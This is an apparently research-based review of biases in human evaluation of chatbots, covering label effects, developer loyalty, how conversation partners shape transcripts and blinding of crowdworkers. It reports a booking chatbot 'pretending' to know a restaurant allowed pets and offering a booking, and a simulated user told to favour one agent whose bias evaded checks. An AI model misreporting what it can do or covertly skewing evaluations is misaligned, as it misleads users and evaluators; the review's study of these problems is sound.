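A bias of 0.23 standard deviations matters because many treatment effects are also small. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome. If assessors added 0.23 standard deviations to a true effect of 0.34, they would exaggerate it by about 68%. Chatbot developers have the same problem when they compare two good models that differ only slightly.

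A conversation partner who also rates the chat is more like a patient reporting on their own condition than like an assessor. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* puts the exaggeration at 0.56 standard deviations when such patients know what treatment they are getting. That is more than twice the figure for assessors, although some of the patients may really have felt better because they expected to.

The results are easier to compare in standard deviations. Those marked "about" follow from the published averages.

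| Source | What people knew or read | What they judged | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Human or AI author | Quality of advice | About 0.15, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Human or AI author | Quality of advice | 0.26 |
| Sun and colleagues | Human or AI author | Trust in health answers | About 0.2 |
| *Know Your Author* | Human or AI author | Short stories | About 0.14, not significant |
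| Liu and colleagues | American or Chinese company | Good intentions and integrity, before use | 0.26 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Stronger or weaker model | Usefulness and intelligence, before use | 0.43 and 0.66 |
| Medical assessors | Treatment or control | Subjective outcomes on a scale | 0.23 |
| Medical patients | Treatment or control | Their own condition | 0.56 |

Suppose two chatbots are equally good and their ratings follow a bell curve. If a label adds 0.25 standard deviations to one chatbot's ratings, that chatbot will get the higher rating in about 57% of comparisons, so a tie will look like a 57% to 43% win. The labels in Haverals and Martin's study had a similar effect, moving choices by 6 to 8 percentage points from the blind result. A label this strong is far too weak to produce BlenderBot's 75% against Meena, which would take a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations.

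The medical figures may slightly overestimate the effect of labels alone. An assessor who works on a trial may hope that the treatment succeeds, so the 0.23 may reflect that hope as well as the label.

### Why would a label change a rating?

A label may affect how hard people look for faults. Sun and colleagues tracked participants' eyes and found that they looked more at the answer when it was labeled as AI, and more at the label when it was labeled as human. This fits the idea that people check an AI's work but trust a person's. But if the extra checking lowered scores by turning up mistakes, the AI label should have lowered the scores of the weaker texts most, since they presumably had more mistakes.

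The scores don't support the idea that the AI label lowers ratings mainly by making people look for faults. In the health study, the label lowered scores by 0.11 points for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's, which people trusted more. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, it lowered them by 0.12 points for human-written advice and 0.22 for GPT-4's advice, which people liked better. These differences are too small to show that the label hurts good texts more.

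Expectation is a better-supported explanation. A rater who is unsure how good a reply is may rely on how good it was supposed to be. Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, raised or lowered expectations with introductory statements in two experiments with 1,260 participants. Higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality. High expectations can also make an ordinary reply disappointing, and Morabito and colleagues did see some disappointment. The oversold participants lowered their opinion with use and the undersold ones raised theirs, but the oversold participants still had the higher opinion at the end.

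Brand attitude is a liking or distrust of the maker, separate from expectations about how well the product works. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest case, because they described both of their invented models as state of the art. Participants expected the same competence from each but still doubted the "Chinese" model's intentions. If that pattern holds for real companies, brand attitude would affect answers about trustworthiness more than answers about usefulness. People may feel more strongly about a company whose products they have used for years, but Morabito and colleagues did not ask participants what they already thought of the named models.

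Labels may also change only what people are willing to say. Nearly all of these experiments rely on questionnaires, so researchers can't tell a changed impression from a polite or cautious answer. To address this, Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces with true labels, false labels or none. The measured brain responses did not differ between real and generated faces, but they did vary with the labels, and a false label produced a stronger signal of re-evaluation than no label. The study used faces rather than chatbot replies, and a different brain response doesn't necessarily mean a different opinion. Still, the result suggests that labels can affect how people process what they see as well as how they describe it. A result from Ma and colleagues also suggests this. Their participants missed their targets 9.7% less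 often with the "new" mouse, and politeness is unlikely to explain that improvement.

Labels seem to matter most when the question leaves room for opinion. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* points out that knowing the treatment is unlikely to bias a count of deaths. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the description did not measurably change the quality of the finished work. Its effect on whether people felt the model had met their expectations was small when they copied an image and largest when they invented funny acronyms, but the acronyms always came last, so time spent with the model could also explain this. A rater checking a sum has little use for a label, but Facebook asked its raters which of two chatbots they would rather talk to, a question with no right answer to check against.

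## Do people with ties to a developer judge its chatbot differently?

The raters in the label experiments had no tie to whoever made the product. Employees who rate their own company's chatbot may also want it to win, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much that affects chatbot ratings. In the clearest related experiment, which used mobile phones, participants strongly favored a product when its supposed developer was present. In studies that compared insiders and outsiders as chatbot raters, the insiders were harsher or saw bigger differences between bots, but none of the insiders had built the bots they rated.

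### The interviewer's own video player

In the summer of 2011, two interviewers in Bangalore showed a short music video to rickshaw drivers on a street and students on a campus. Each person watched it on two identical smartphones running the same software, but the interviewer said that one of them used "my new player". The interviewer then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Of the 200 men Dell and colleagues surveyed, 103 chose the interviewer's phone, 41 chose the other, and 56 saw no difference.

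The paper's 2.5-to-1 ratio excludes those 56 people. If they had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about 66% of participants would have picked the interviewer's phone and 34% the other. Those percentages are fairer to compare with results from a chatbot study in which raters must pick a winner.

One interviewer had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the drivers' language. The other was a white foreigner who didn't, so the local interviewer translated. In a second experiment, the team made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate, and the interviewer claimed the worse clip as hers. Each row below covers 50 people.

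| Clips | Who claimed one | Participants | Chose the claimed or worse clip | Chose the other clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Foreign interviewer | Drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Foreign interviewer | Students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Identical | Local interviewer | Drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical | Local interviewer | Students | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| One worse | Nobody | Drivers | 4 | 38 | 8 |
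| One worse | Foreign interviewer | Drivers | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| One worse | Local interviewer | Drivers | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| One worse | Nobody | Students | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| One worse | Foreign interviewer | Students | 10 | 38 | 2 |

With identical clips, the ratio was highest, at 5 to 1, when the foreigner asked drivers and lowest, at 1.7 to 1, when the local interviewer asked students. Chance alone could explain the lowest ratio, but the local interviewer's results are statistically significant when the drivers and students are pooled.

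The comparison with a worse clip is the better test, because the two clips really differed, as two chatbots' replies do. Only 4 of 50 drivers chose the worse clip when nobody claimed it, but 27 did when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. In their abstract, Dell and colleagues write that people preferred her product even when it was obviously inferior. That is a little too strong, since 27 votes for the worse clip against 19 for the better one could easily be luck, though the rise from 4 to 27 could not. Most students still picked the better clip, but the number who picked the worse one rose from 1 to 10.

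Some of this effect may come from the script, which called the interviewer's player "new". Ma and colleagues later found that people choosing between identical products picked the one called "new" up to 77% of the time. In Bangalore, 72% of people who expressed a preference chose the interviewer's phone, so novelty might account for much of the result with identical clips. It cannot explain why drivers answered the two interviewers differently, because both read out the same script. In the second experiment, 59% of drivers who picked a clip chose the worse one for the foreigner, compared with 38% for the local interviewer, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The foreigner's higher social status may have caused this difference, or the presence of an interpreter, but the experiment can't separate the two.

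It is unclear whether participants believed what they said. Many gave detailed reasons, including a student who praised the frame rate and resolution of the interviewer's clip, which was identical to the other. Dell and colleagues take such comments as a sign that participants really saw a difference. They may have, but the interviewer asked everyone to explain their choice, so a person who had picked her phone out of politeness also needed a reason. One participant asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion wasn't the right one, which sounds more like worry about pleasing her than a judgement of the video.

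These were face-to-face interviews of two or three minutes between women with a university education and men, half of whom had much less education. A crowdworker who rates transcripts at home never meets the developer and probably feels little of this pressure. The participants were also outsiders with no obligation to the developer, so the experiment measured the effect of a developer's presence rather than an employee's loyalty. Still, it seems relevant to a company where the people trying out a new model know and regularly see the colleagues who made it.

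### Amazon's employees in the first Alexa Prize

The largest comparison of how insiders and the public rate chatbots comes from Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for the company's voice assistant. When a customer said "Alexa, let's chat", the system picked one of 15 bots at random, didn't reveal which, and afterwards asked for a rating of one to five stars. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) report in *Conversational AI* that more than a thousand Amazon employees also volunteered as judges and were randomly assigned the same unidentified bots. Public ratings alone decided two of the three finalists, while Amazon chose the third, partly on its employees' scores.

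The employees put the bots in nearly the same order as the public did. The correlation was 0.93, though with only 15 bots the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. But the employees' average score was 20% lower.

Amazon had built none of the bots, and the employees didn't know which university's bot they were talking to, so this is not a test of loyalty to a developer. Any loyalty they felt to the competition itself should have raised their scores.

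The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. Customers rated how they felt about speaking with the bot again, while employees rated how coherent and engaging the conversation had been. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) describe another group from the same competition, more than 2,000 Alexa users whom Amazon recruited to rate how engaging their conversations were. This group gave an average of 2.4 stars, again 20% lower than the public's 3.0. The team suggests that people who are told to look for engagement notice when it is missing. Familiarity may also matter, since users who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8.

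The 2,000 people in the second paper may include some of the employees described in the first. The two groups are the same size, and the correlation between their ratings and the public's is 0.93 for both. The second paper's result would nearly settle the question if the 2,000 were ordinary customers, but if they include employees, it doesn't show that outsiders would have been just as harsh.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) also misread the second paper. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, they cite it as finding low agreement between Amazon's employees and the public. But Venkatesh and colleagues never mention employees as raters, and the low agreement they report is between individual users. One person might give a bot five stars for its humor while another finds it ignorant. The correlation for employees can still be high because averaging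 over thousands of conversations removes most of this disagreement.

If the same group rates every bot and marks them all down by the same amount, the comparison between bots is unaffected. But if employees rate one bot and the public rates another, two equally good bots could score 2.4 and 3.0. Insiders are not always the harsher group, since in Google's check on XiaoIce they were slightly more generous than crowdworkers.

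### Three developers, students and crowdworkers

Finch and colleagues looked at how far apart raters place the bots, which a high correlation can hide. They used 400 conversations, each 30 turns long, with four chatbots from 2020 and 2021, and collected ratings on eight qualities, such as consistency and emotional understanding. Forty-six students rated their own conversations with the bots, while eight other students, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers rated conversations they had only read.

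The three developers were working on a university chatbot. None had worked on any of the four bots in the study, although the paper's authors had previously developed one of them, Emora. The developers therefore had professional expertise but no obvious reason to favor a particular bot.

The developers saw larger differences between the bots than any other group did. The study measured these differences as effect sizes. For ratings on a scale, an effect size is the gap between two bots' average scores divided by the spread of those scores. On many of the eight qualities, the developers' effect sizes differed from another group's by more than 0.4. When the other groups scored conversations from 1 to 5, their effect sizes rarely differed from one another by more than 0.2.

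Surprisingly, on most qualities, the two groups that agreed most closely about individual conversations included the developers. Finch and colleagues suggest that when the developers did disagree with others, they gave more extreme scores, and that these scores widened the differences between the bots' averages.

The developers' closer agreement with one another could have contributed to a larger effect size. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 among the crowdworkers. Consistent scoring reduces the spread of scores. Effect size is the gap in points divided by that spread, so a smaller spread gives a larger effect size even if the gap is the same.

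The developers also rated fewer conversations than the crowdworkers, 177 compared with 400. With the developers' 44 or so conversations per bot, two equally good bots will appear about 0.17 apart on average by chance, compared with 0.11 for 100 conversations per bot. The difference between these figures is too small to explain the result, but it is in the same direction. There were also only three developers, so if one tended to use the ends of the scale, that habit would affect the ratings of a third of the group.

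Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think of a bot. That seems sensible even on this limited evidence, since researchers who want the public's opinion can ask the public. They also suggest that expertise affects ratings more than other rater characteristics do, but they base this on only three experts, which is too few to support it.

### Separating loyalty from expertise

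Amazon's employees were harsher on all the bots, and the three developers spread the bots further apart. Loyalty would do something else, which is to add a bonus for one bot only. Suppose the public would give a bot an average score of q. An insider's average score is then roughly

**m × q − h + L**

where h is the insider's harshness, m is how much the insider stretches the differences between bots, and L is a loyalty bonus that applies only to the insider's own bot. When an insider compares that bot with a competitor's, the harshness cancels out:

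**insider's gap = m × public's gap + L**

A single comparison can't show whether employees favor their own company's chatbot or stretch all differences between chatbots more than the public does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public rates a company's new chatbot 0.2 points above a rival, and the company's employees rate it 0.3 points above. Impartial employees would produce this result if they stretched differences by half (m = 1.5). Employees who didn't stretch differences would produce it if they gave their company's chatbot a loyalty bonus of 0.1 points.

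The formula also shows how insiders can judge their own product too harshly. If the public finds the company's chatbot slightly worse than the rival, employees who notice differences in quality more readily and feel no loyalty to the company will find it much worse. A developer who has spent months looking at a model's mistakes may well judge it more harshly than anyone else. Even if this makes insiders useful for finding faults, it doesn't show that their average scores can be trusted.

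A company could cheaply estimate how much expertise and taste affect its employees' ratings by asking the employees who rated its own chatbot, and some members of the public, to rate two chatbots that belong to neither the company nor its partners. Neither group would have a stake in either chatbot, so if employees saw a larger gap between the two than the public did, the difference would come from expertise or taste. This assumes that employees are equally demanding of everyone's chatbots, which may not be true.

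A randomised experiment would be better. Researchers can't assign people to employers at random, but they can randomise the name at the top of a transcript. Take two companies, A and B, and collect conversations with a third company's chatbot, so that no employee recognises the style of their own. Label each conversation at random as coming from A's chatbot or B's, and have employees of both companies rate them. For each group of employees, calculate how much higher the conversations score under A's name than under B's. The average loyalty effect is

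**½ × (difference for A's employees − difference for B's employees)**

If A has the better reputation, its name will raise scores in both groups, and the subtraction removes that effect. It also removes differences in how harshly the groups score, because each group is compared only with itself. Expertise doesn't affect the result as long as the two workforces are about equally expert.

The experiment would need 500 employees, giving one rating each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a loyalty effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which is about the size of many label effects. Amazon found twice that many volunteers in 2017. It would be harder to persuade two competitors to let their staff take part in a study that might embarrass both companies, and using false names would mean deceiving the employees.

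Researchers can't assign people to employers at random, but they can randomly give crowdworkers a stake in a chatbot. Half of the crowdworkers might spend twenty minutes writing instructions that shape one chatbot's personality, while the other half do the same for a different chatbot. Everyone then rates both, knowing which is which. Because chance decided who worked on which chatbot, any preference for the one they had worked on would have to come from that work. This would probably underestimate the effect of working for a developer, since twenty minutes of work creates a much weaker tie than a career does.

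No chatbot study published through 2026 seems to have run either experiment. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) instead examines a commercial tie, in which companies rank AI models on private tests while also selling training data to the models' developers. The paper simulates two such companies in the most innocent case, where neither passes on any test questions. Even then, some of the people who write a company's training data may also judge its tests. A model trained on their answers could suit their taste, so they might prefer it without knowing its name or caring who wins. Neither blinding nor a rule against hiring the developer's employees would help.

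### What happens when developers evaluate their own products in other fields

Education and psychotherapy researchers have compared whole studies by who ran them. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf et al., 2020) found that educational programmes looked substantially more effective when their developers had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder et al., 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' attachment to a therapy and how well it performed in their studies.

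Neither figure isolates the effect of who does the rating. A developer who runs a study may also choose the test, train the teachers or therapists and decide whether to publish. Good results could also cause the attachment, since a researcher may have become attached to a therapy after seeing it work. Similarly, a chatbot company might carefully tune its own model for a comparison and run the competitor's on default settings. Even independent raters who knew nothing about the models would record the advantage this created.

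Dell and colleagues describe a public health example that is closer to the Bangalore phone study. In earlier research in Indonesia, government workers in health centres collected patients' opinions of the care there. The patients tended to hold back criticism, which made the satisfaction data less useful. The researchers who reported this thought that asking patients about events might work better than asking for opinions.

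### Medical studies whose raters were also the authors

Studies of medical chatbots need doctors to judge the answers, and the most readily available doctors are often the ones writing the paper. These doctors have a stake in the study, and sometimes a connection to the human service the chatbot competes with, but they usually have no tie to the chatbot's developer.

The best-known example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 questions posted on a public forum. The raters were licensed health professionals who, according to EBSCO's *Physicians vs. AI Chatbots*, had also co-written the study. They saw the replies in random order without names. Physician's Weekly reported that they preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

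A later study, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic. So the original result did not depend on having authors as raters. The replication is stronger evidence about empathy than about medical quality, because most people recruited online cannot check whether medical advice is correct.

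Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, found the reverse in another study rated by its own authors. They used 70 questions about medication that staff and others had sent to a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, where several of the authors work. Three doctors from the research team compared the centre's answers with GPT-3.5's, by then an old model. They preferred the centre's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, respectively.

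To blind the three doctors, the team removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled each pair of answers. But when asked which answers came from ChatGPT, the doctors got 69, 70 and 70 right. In practice, they could tell the chatbot's answers from those of the service it was compared with, which was run by their own team's medical school.

Loyalty can't fully explain the ratings, because GPT-3.5 made some alarming mistakes. It described the antibiotic ingredient tazobactam as a sedative, and Actrapid, which is insulin, as a painkiller. Two investigators who were not raters identified these errors. The most experienced rater found factual errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers and 12 of the centre's.

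The agreement among the three doctors is less reassuring. They agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better (0.94, where 1 is perfect) but much less about which answers contained errors (0.49). They may have agreed on the better answer because the difference in quality was large, or because they judged the answers by source and found reasons afterwards. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the failed blinding could have led to confirmation bias, and that their raters might share a general distrust of medical advice from AI.

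Their paper also mentions a Danish study with a very different result. Helgestad and colleagues had ChatGPT answer clinicians' questions about medication, and raters who were neither independent nor blind judged GPT-3.5's answers equal to or better than the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases. The other study also used raters with ties and tested the same version of ChatGPT on similar questions, but found its answers almost always worse. The questions, the languages and the human answers all differed, so it is impossible to say how much the raters contributed to the difference in results. Together, the studies do not show that insiders consistently favor either the human or the chatbot.

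Other medical studies divide the work in ways that create similar problems:

- In *Performance of ChatGPT on the India Undergraduate Community Medicine Examination*, one author typed the exam questions into ChatGPT. The same author then had the final say on the mark whenever two other examiners differed by more than 33%.
- For *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, three physicians with long experience of the study clinic's patients rated answers from three chatbots and from nurses. Beforehand they had worked out with the research team what each measure meant. This makes ratings more consistent, but it also gives raters a good idea of what the team is looking for.
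- In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, five heart specialists rated three GPT models alongside one fellow specialist, without being told who had written what. The paper identifies all six by initials, so they were probably all authors. If so, the raters were judging a colleague.

Krichevsky and colleagues defend using authors as raters. They argue that the ratings required different levels of medical experience that only people directly involved in the study could provide, and that leaving such people off the list of authors would have been misleading. The point about authorship is fair, since hiding a rater's involvement would be worse than declaring it. But it is harder to accept that only people involved in the study could do the rating, because the study needed two junior doctors and a specialist in clinical pharmacology, and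 other hospitals employ such people. Schmidgall and colleagues hired 15 outside psychiatrists for a similar job.

If money is short, an outside specialist could rate a random 20 of the 70 pairs as a partial check. If outside specialists would prefer the chatbot's answer in one case in five, a sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one such case. Finding one would show the authors that their own score of 70 out of 70 was too high.

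## Why does it matter who holds the conversation if someone else rates it?

Even blind, independent raters can judge only the replies in front of them, and those depend partly on what the conversation partner typed. If one bot had easier partners than another, its replies may really be better, and careful raters will score them higher. When two bots have talked with different groups of people,

**gap between transcripts = gap between bots + gap between partners**

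Better raters, or more of them, measure the left side more accurately. They cannot split the right side into its two parts.

### How a partner shapes a transcript

The topic matters because a bot can only make mistakes about things that come up. Roller and colleagues found surprisingly few factual errors in crowdworkers' conversations with BlenderBot. They attributed this to the evaluation, in which chats began with "Hi!", stayed on shallow topics and rarely lasted long enough to go deeper.

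A partner who knows a bot well can avoid its weak points, perhaps without noticing, or target them. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that people occasionally say unusual things to a chatbot to test its limits. They also found that the base version of Meena repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. In one example, the partner asked about one destination after another until the bot kept repeating "I'd love to go to Japan too". A partner who changed the subject or said goodbye earlier might never have exposed the fault.

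The conversation partner's politeness may affect both the bot and the rater. A bot is likely to answer a friendly message in a friendly way, and a rater who sees the partner thank the bot may conclude that the conversation went well.

The length of a person's messages is harder to interpret because long messages give the bot more to respond to, and a talkative bot also draws longer messages, as BlenderBot did. Statistically correcting for short messages might therefore remove some of the evidence that a bot was dull.

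When a bot misunderstands, the partner can rephrase the request, complain or give up. Rephrasing can help the conversation recover quickly, so a patient partner produces a better transcript than an impatient one.

Some of Meena's conversation partners greeted the bot by name, which reveals its identity to raters even if the speakers are relabelled as A and B.

Finally, somebody may remove conversations before the raters see them. Suppose raters would give a bot 4 out of 5 for 95 conversations and 1 out of 5 for five others in which it was offensive. Its average would be 3.85, but removing the five offensive conversations would raise it to 4.0. Removing conversations that the partner abandoned would have a similar effect, because people tend to abandon the bad ones.

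An invented example shows how a small choice by the person chatting could change the rating. A bot is good at suggesting recipes but tends to lose track of details from earlier messages. An employee of the developer and a stranger each tell it that their vegetarian sister is visiting. The bot asks what they have planned, and both say they want to cook dinner.

The conversations diverge at the next message. The employee, who is used to how the bot's memory works, asks for "a good vegetarian dish for two", gets a mushroom risotto, and goes on to discuss dessert. The stranger asks, "What should we cook?", gets a roast chicken, complains, receives an apology and a recipe for salmon, and leaves. Blind raters give the first conversation a 5 and the second a 2. Both scores are fair, even though the bot was the same and the employee had only repeated the word "vegetarian". An employee looking for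 faults might have asked the stranger's question on purpose.

### Partners who knew what the system could do

*Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar difference with GALAXY, a chatbot for finding and booking hotels and restaurants. GALAXY was among the best research systems of its kind at the time. The researchers randomly divided 20 people into two equal groups and asked each person to hold five conversations.

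The first group had goals that the system could handle, such as finding a guesthouse in the north of the city with free parking and booking it for three people. They behaved like users who knew its scope, asking about things in its database. The second group had part of such a goal plus one or two realistic requests outside that scope, such as asking about cancellation policies or whether a restaurant allowed pets.

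| | Goals within the system's scope | Goals partly outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 49 |
| Finished without trouble | 24 | 4 |
| Average length, in exchanges | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Irrelevant replies | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| "Pretending" | 2.4% | 23.6% |

"Pretending" means the system acted as if it could meet a request when it couldn't. When one participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly, the system had no such information but answered yes and offered to make a booking, which the participant accepted. Participants didn't report pretending as a problem because they had no way to notice it. An outside rater would probably miss it too, so a transcript can look good even when the participant has asked a question the system can't answer.

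The gap between 24 and 4 exaggerates the effect of familiarity alone, because the second group's goals were partly impossible, while a real newcomer might ask only for things the system can do. Familiarity also came from the instructions rather than experience, and participants did no better in their fifth conversation than in their first. The lead author labelled the errors and could presumably tell from the requests which group a conversation belonged to.

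All 20 participants worked for a large technology company, so the study cannot compare employees with outsiders. It does show that employees don't automatically produce flattering transcripts. Their requests mattered a great deal, and those who asked for things outside the system's scope ran into trouble in 45 of 49 conversations.

GALAXY is now obsolete. Kim and colleagues also gave some of the problem messages to GPT-4 Turbo, which avoided most of the other errors but still pretended.

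### The same agent with different partners

More recent studies can measure a partner's influence without relying on a rater's opinion. They use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent must, for instance, change an airline booking or process a return. A program then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but two teams replaced it with people and compared the results.

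In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 crowdworkers and 31 simulated customers bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed the model that played the customer and separately recruited people from four countries. The rows below are comparable only within each pair, because the agents and tasks differ.

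| Agent | Who played the customer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | People | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | The simulated customer with the highest result | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o | White Americans who speak Standard American English | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |

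The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so luck may have raised it a little, but the agent also looked better with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulated customers are too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Some simulated customers also gave far more order numbers and other details at once. These habits occurred together, so the study can't show how much politeness alone contributed.

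The 11-point dialect gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They had assigned tasks at random, so no group was systematically given harder ones. The differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not significant.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see what had gone wrong. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. A rater who sees only that a task failed could easily blame the agent for the customer's misunderstanding.

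A developer's employees probably have more experience with its chatbot than most people, and experience may help. In a report on the use of its chatbot Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was 4 points after the company adjusted for the task, model, country and other factors. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways the company couldn't measure, and people who had given up on Claude were missing from the data. So the 4-point difference may not all come from practice, but it gives a rough idea of the advantage that experienced users could bring.

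### Fixed contexts or free chat?

In a static evaluation, no bot can benefit from kinder partners, but the format can change which bot scores higher. In the Meena study, DialoGPT beat Cleverbot 51% to 44% on fixed contexts but lost 48% to 56% in free chat.

Most of Cleverbot's gain came from specificity, which rose from 28% to 45%. Adiwardana and colleagues offer two explanations. In free chat, Cleverbot could steer the conversation towards topics it handled well. It also handled greetings and goodbyes well, and these could make up much of a conversation as short as 14 turns. Steering is arguably a real skill that benefits users, but the greetings and goodbyes look more like padding. People also scored higher in free chat, at 86% compared with 82%, so part of Cleverbot's gain may have come from the format.

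Fixed contexts also limit what a study can test. The Meena contexts were mostly social conversation and left out arithmetic and harder factual questions. They were at most three turns long, too short to reveal the repetition that appeared late in Meena's chats. When user messages are written in advance, the second can't respond to the bot's answer to the first. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of simulated users, criticises prewritten messages for producing unnatural, shallow conversations.

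Static evaluation doesn't necessarily take less rating time. In the Meena study, five crowdworkers judged each of the 1,477 static replies, which took 7,385 judgements per bot. An interactive evaluation needed only about 700 labelled replies, though people had to hold 100 conversations first. The static contexts can be reused, but interactive evaluation needs new conversations for each new bot.

Free chat scores were at least as repeatable as scores on fixed contexts. Google ran each kind of evaluation seven times on the base version of Meena, and the standard deviation was 2 points on fixed contexts and 1 point in free chat. This suggests that random noise was small, but a bias shared by all the conversation partners would have appeared in all seven free chat results.

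### Other remedies and what they cost

Developers can replace human partners by having a bot talk to a copy of itself. This is cheap and quick, but it exposes the bot only to its own style of conversation. Using another model as the partner avoids that problem, though the τ-bench results show that the choice of model matters.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a loyal conversation partner. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of the sets of checks from three earlier studies detected it, though the team's own new checks did. People may not show loyalty in the same way as a model instructed to, but the result suggests that a biased partner's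 conversations can look normal.

The best protection is to assign human partners to bots at random and not tell them which bot they have. Random assignment balances the groups' experience, patience and dialect on average, but an employee who recognises the company's bot may still treat it more kindly, so both partners and raters need to be blinded.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 student conversations for *Don't Forget Your ABC's* by sending out links that each led a student to a random pair of bots. Paid annotators who had taken no part in the conversations rated them for that study, and developers and crowdworkers rated them later. The students received a $5 gift card for every six conversations, so the whole collection cost about $330. Rating a conversation as a whole took about 2.8 minutes, so rating all 400 cost roughly $370 at the annotators' estimated $20 an hour. Scoring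 every reply on eight qualities took about 20 minutes per conversation and would have cost seven times as much.

At these prices, a large company can hardly argue that it must use its own staff to save money. But random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the kind of conversation partner in the study. Finch and colleagues note that their students were cooperative, and that similar chatbots reliably produce offensive language when people provoke them.

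The number of partners also matters. Conversations by the same person resemble one another, so 100 conversations with five people provide less information than 100 with fifty. If each partner holds m conversations and the correlation between scores from the same partner is ρ, then n conversations are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take ρ = 0.2, an invented but plausible value. Five partners with 20 conversations each provide the equivalent of about 21 independent conversations, while fifty partners with two each provide about 83. In the hotel and restaurant study, individuals differed significantly even after the analysis allowed for their group, so ρ is unlikely to be zero.

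Recruiting fifty partners on a crowdwork platform is hardly more trouble than recruiting five. It also helps to have each partner talk to both bots being compared, as the students did with their random pairs. A blunt or impatient student then affects both transcripts, and much of that influence cancels when the experimenter subtracts one bot's score from the other's.

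## How do you run an evaluation that keeps crowdworkers blind?

A blind study hides the models' names and which result the sponsor hopes for, and it randomizes anything else that participants could read as a hint. None of this takes unusual skill or much money, but each cue needs its own remedy, and it is easy to miss one.

### From recruitment to analysis

When a company asks crowdworkers whether they prefer its new chatbot to a competitor's, those who see the company's name in the recruitment notice can guess which bot is supposed to win. The company can remove that cue by hiring an outside team to recruit under the team's own name, through a platform such as Prolific, and reveal the sponsor afterwards. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (Su, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used Prolific to recruit 60 programmers, who compared model-written and human-written descriptions of computer code.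 The study isn't about chatbots, but it is unusually explicit about bias and gives a remedy for each of four kinds.

The instructions should say that the study compares two chatbots and that either may be better. Words such as "our" or "improved" reveal which result the sponsor wants, and Ma and colleagues showed how much the word "new" alone can influence people. The question should be neutral too. Su and colleagues tried to avoid leading people by asking how far they agreed with a statement borrowed from earlier research. This only partly solves the problem, because people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) avoided that tendency by always showing people an AI-written Reddit discussion beside a real one and having them try to tell which was which.

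Written instructions also remove the experimenter's tone of voice as a cue, provided people read them. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, gave participants two minutes to answer two questions about the task. Anyone who failed saw the instructions again, and a second failure ended their participation.

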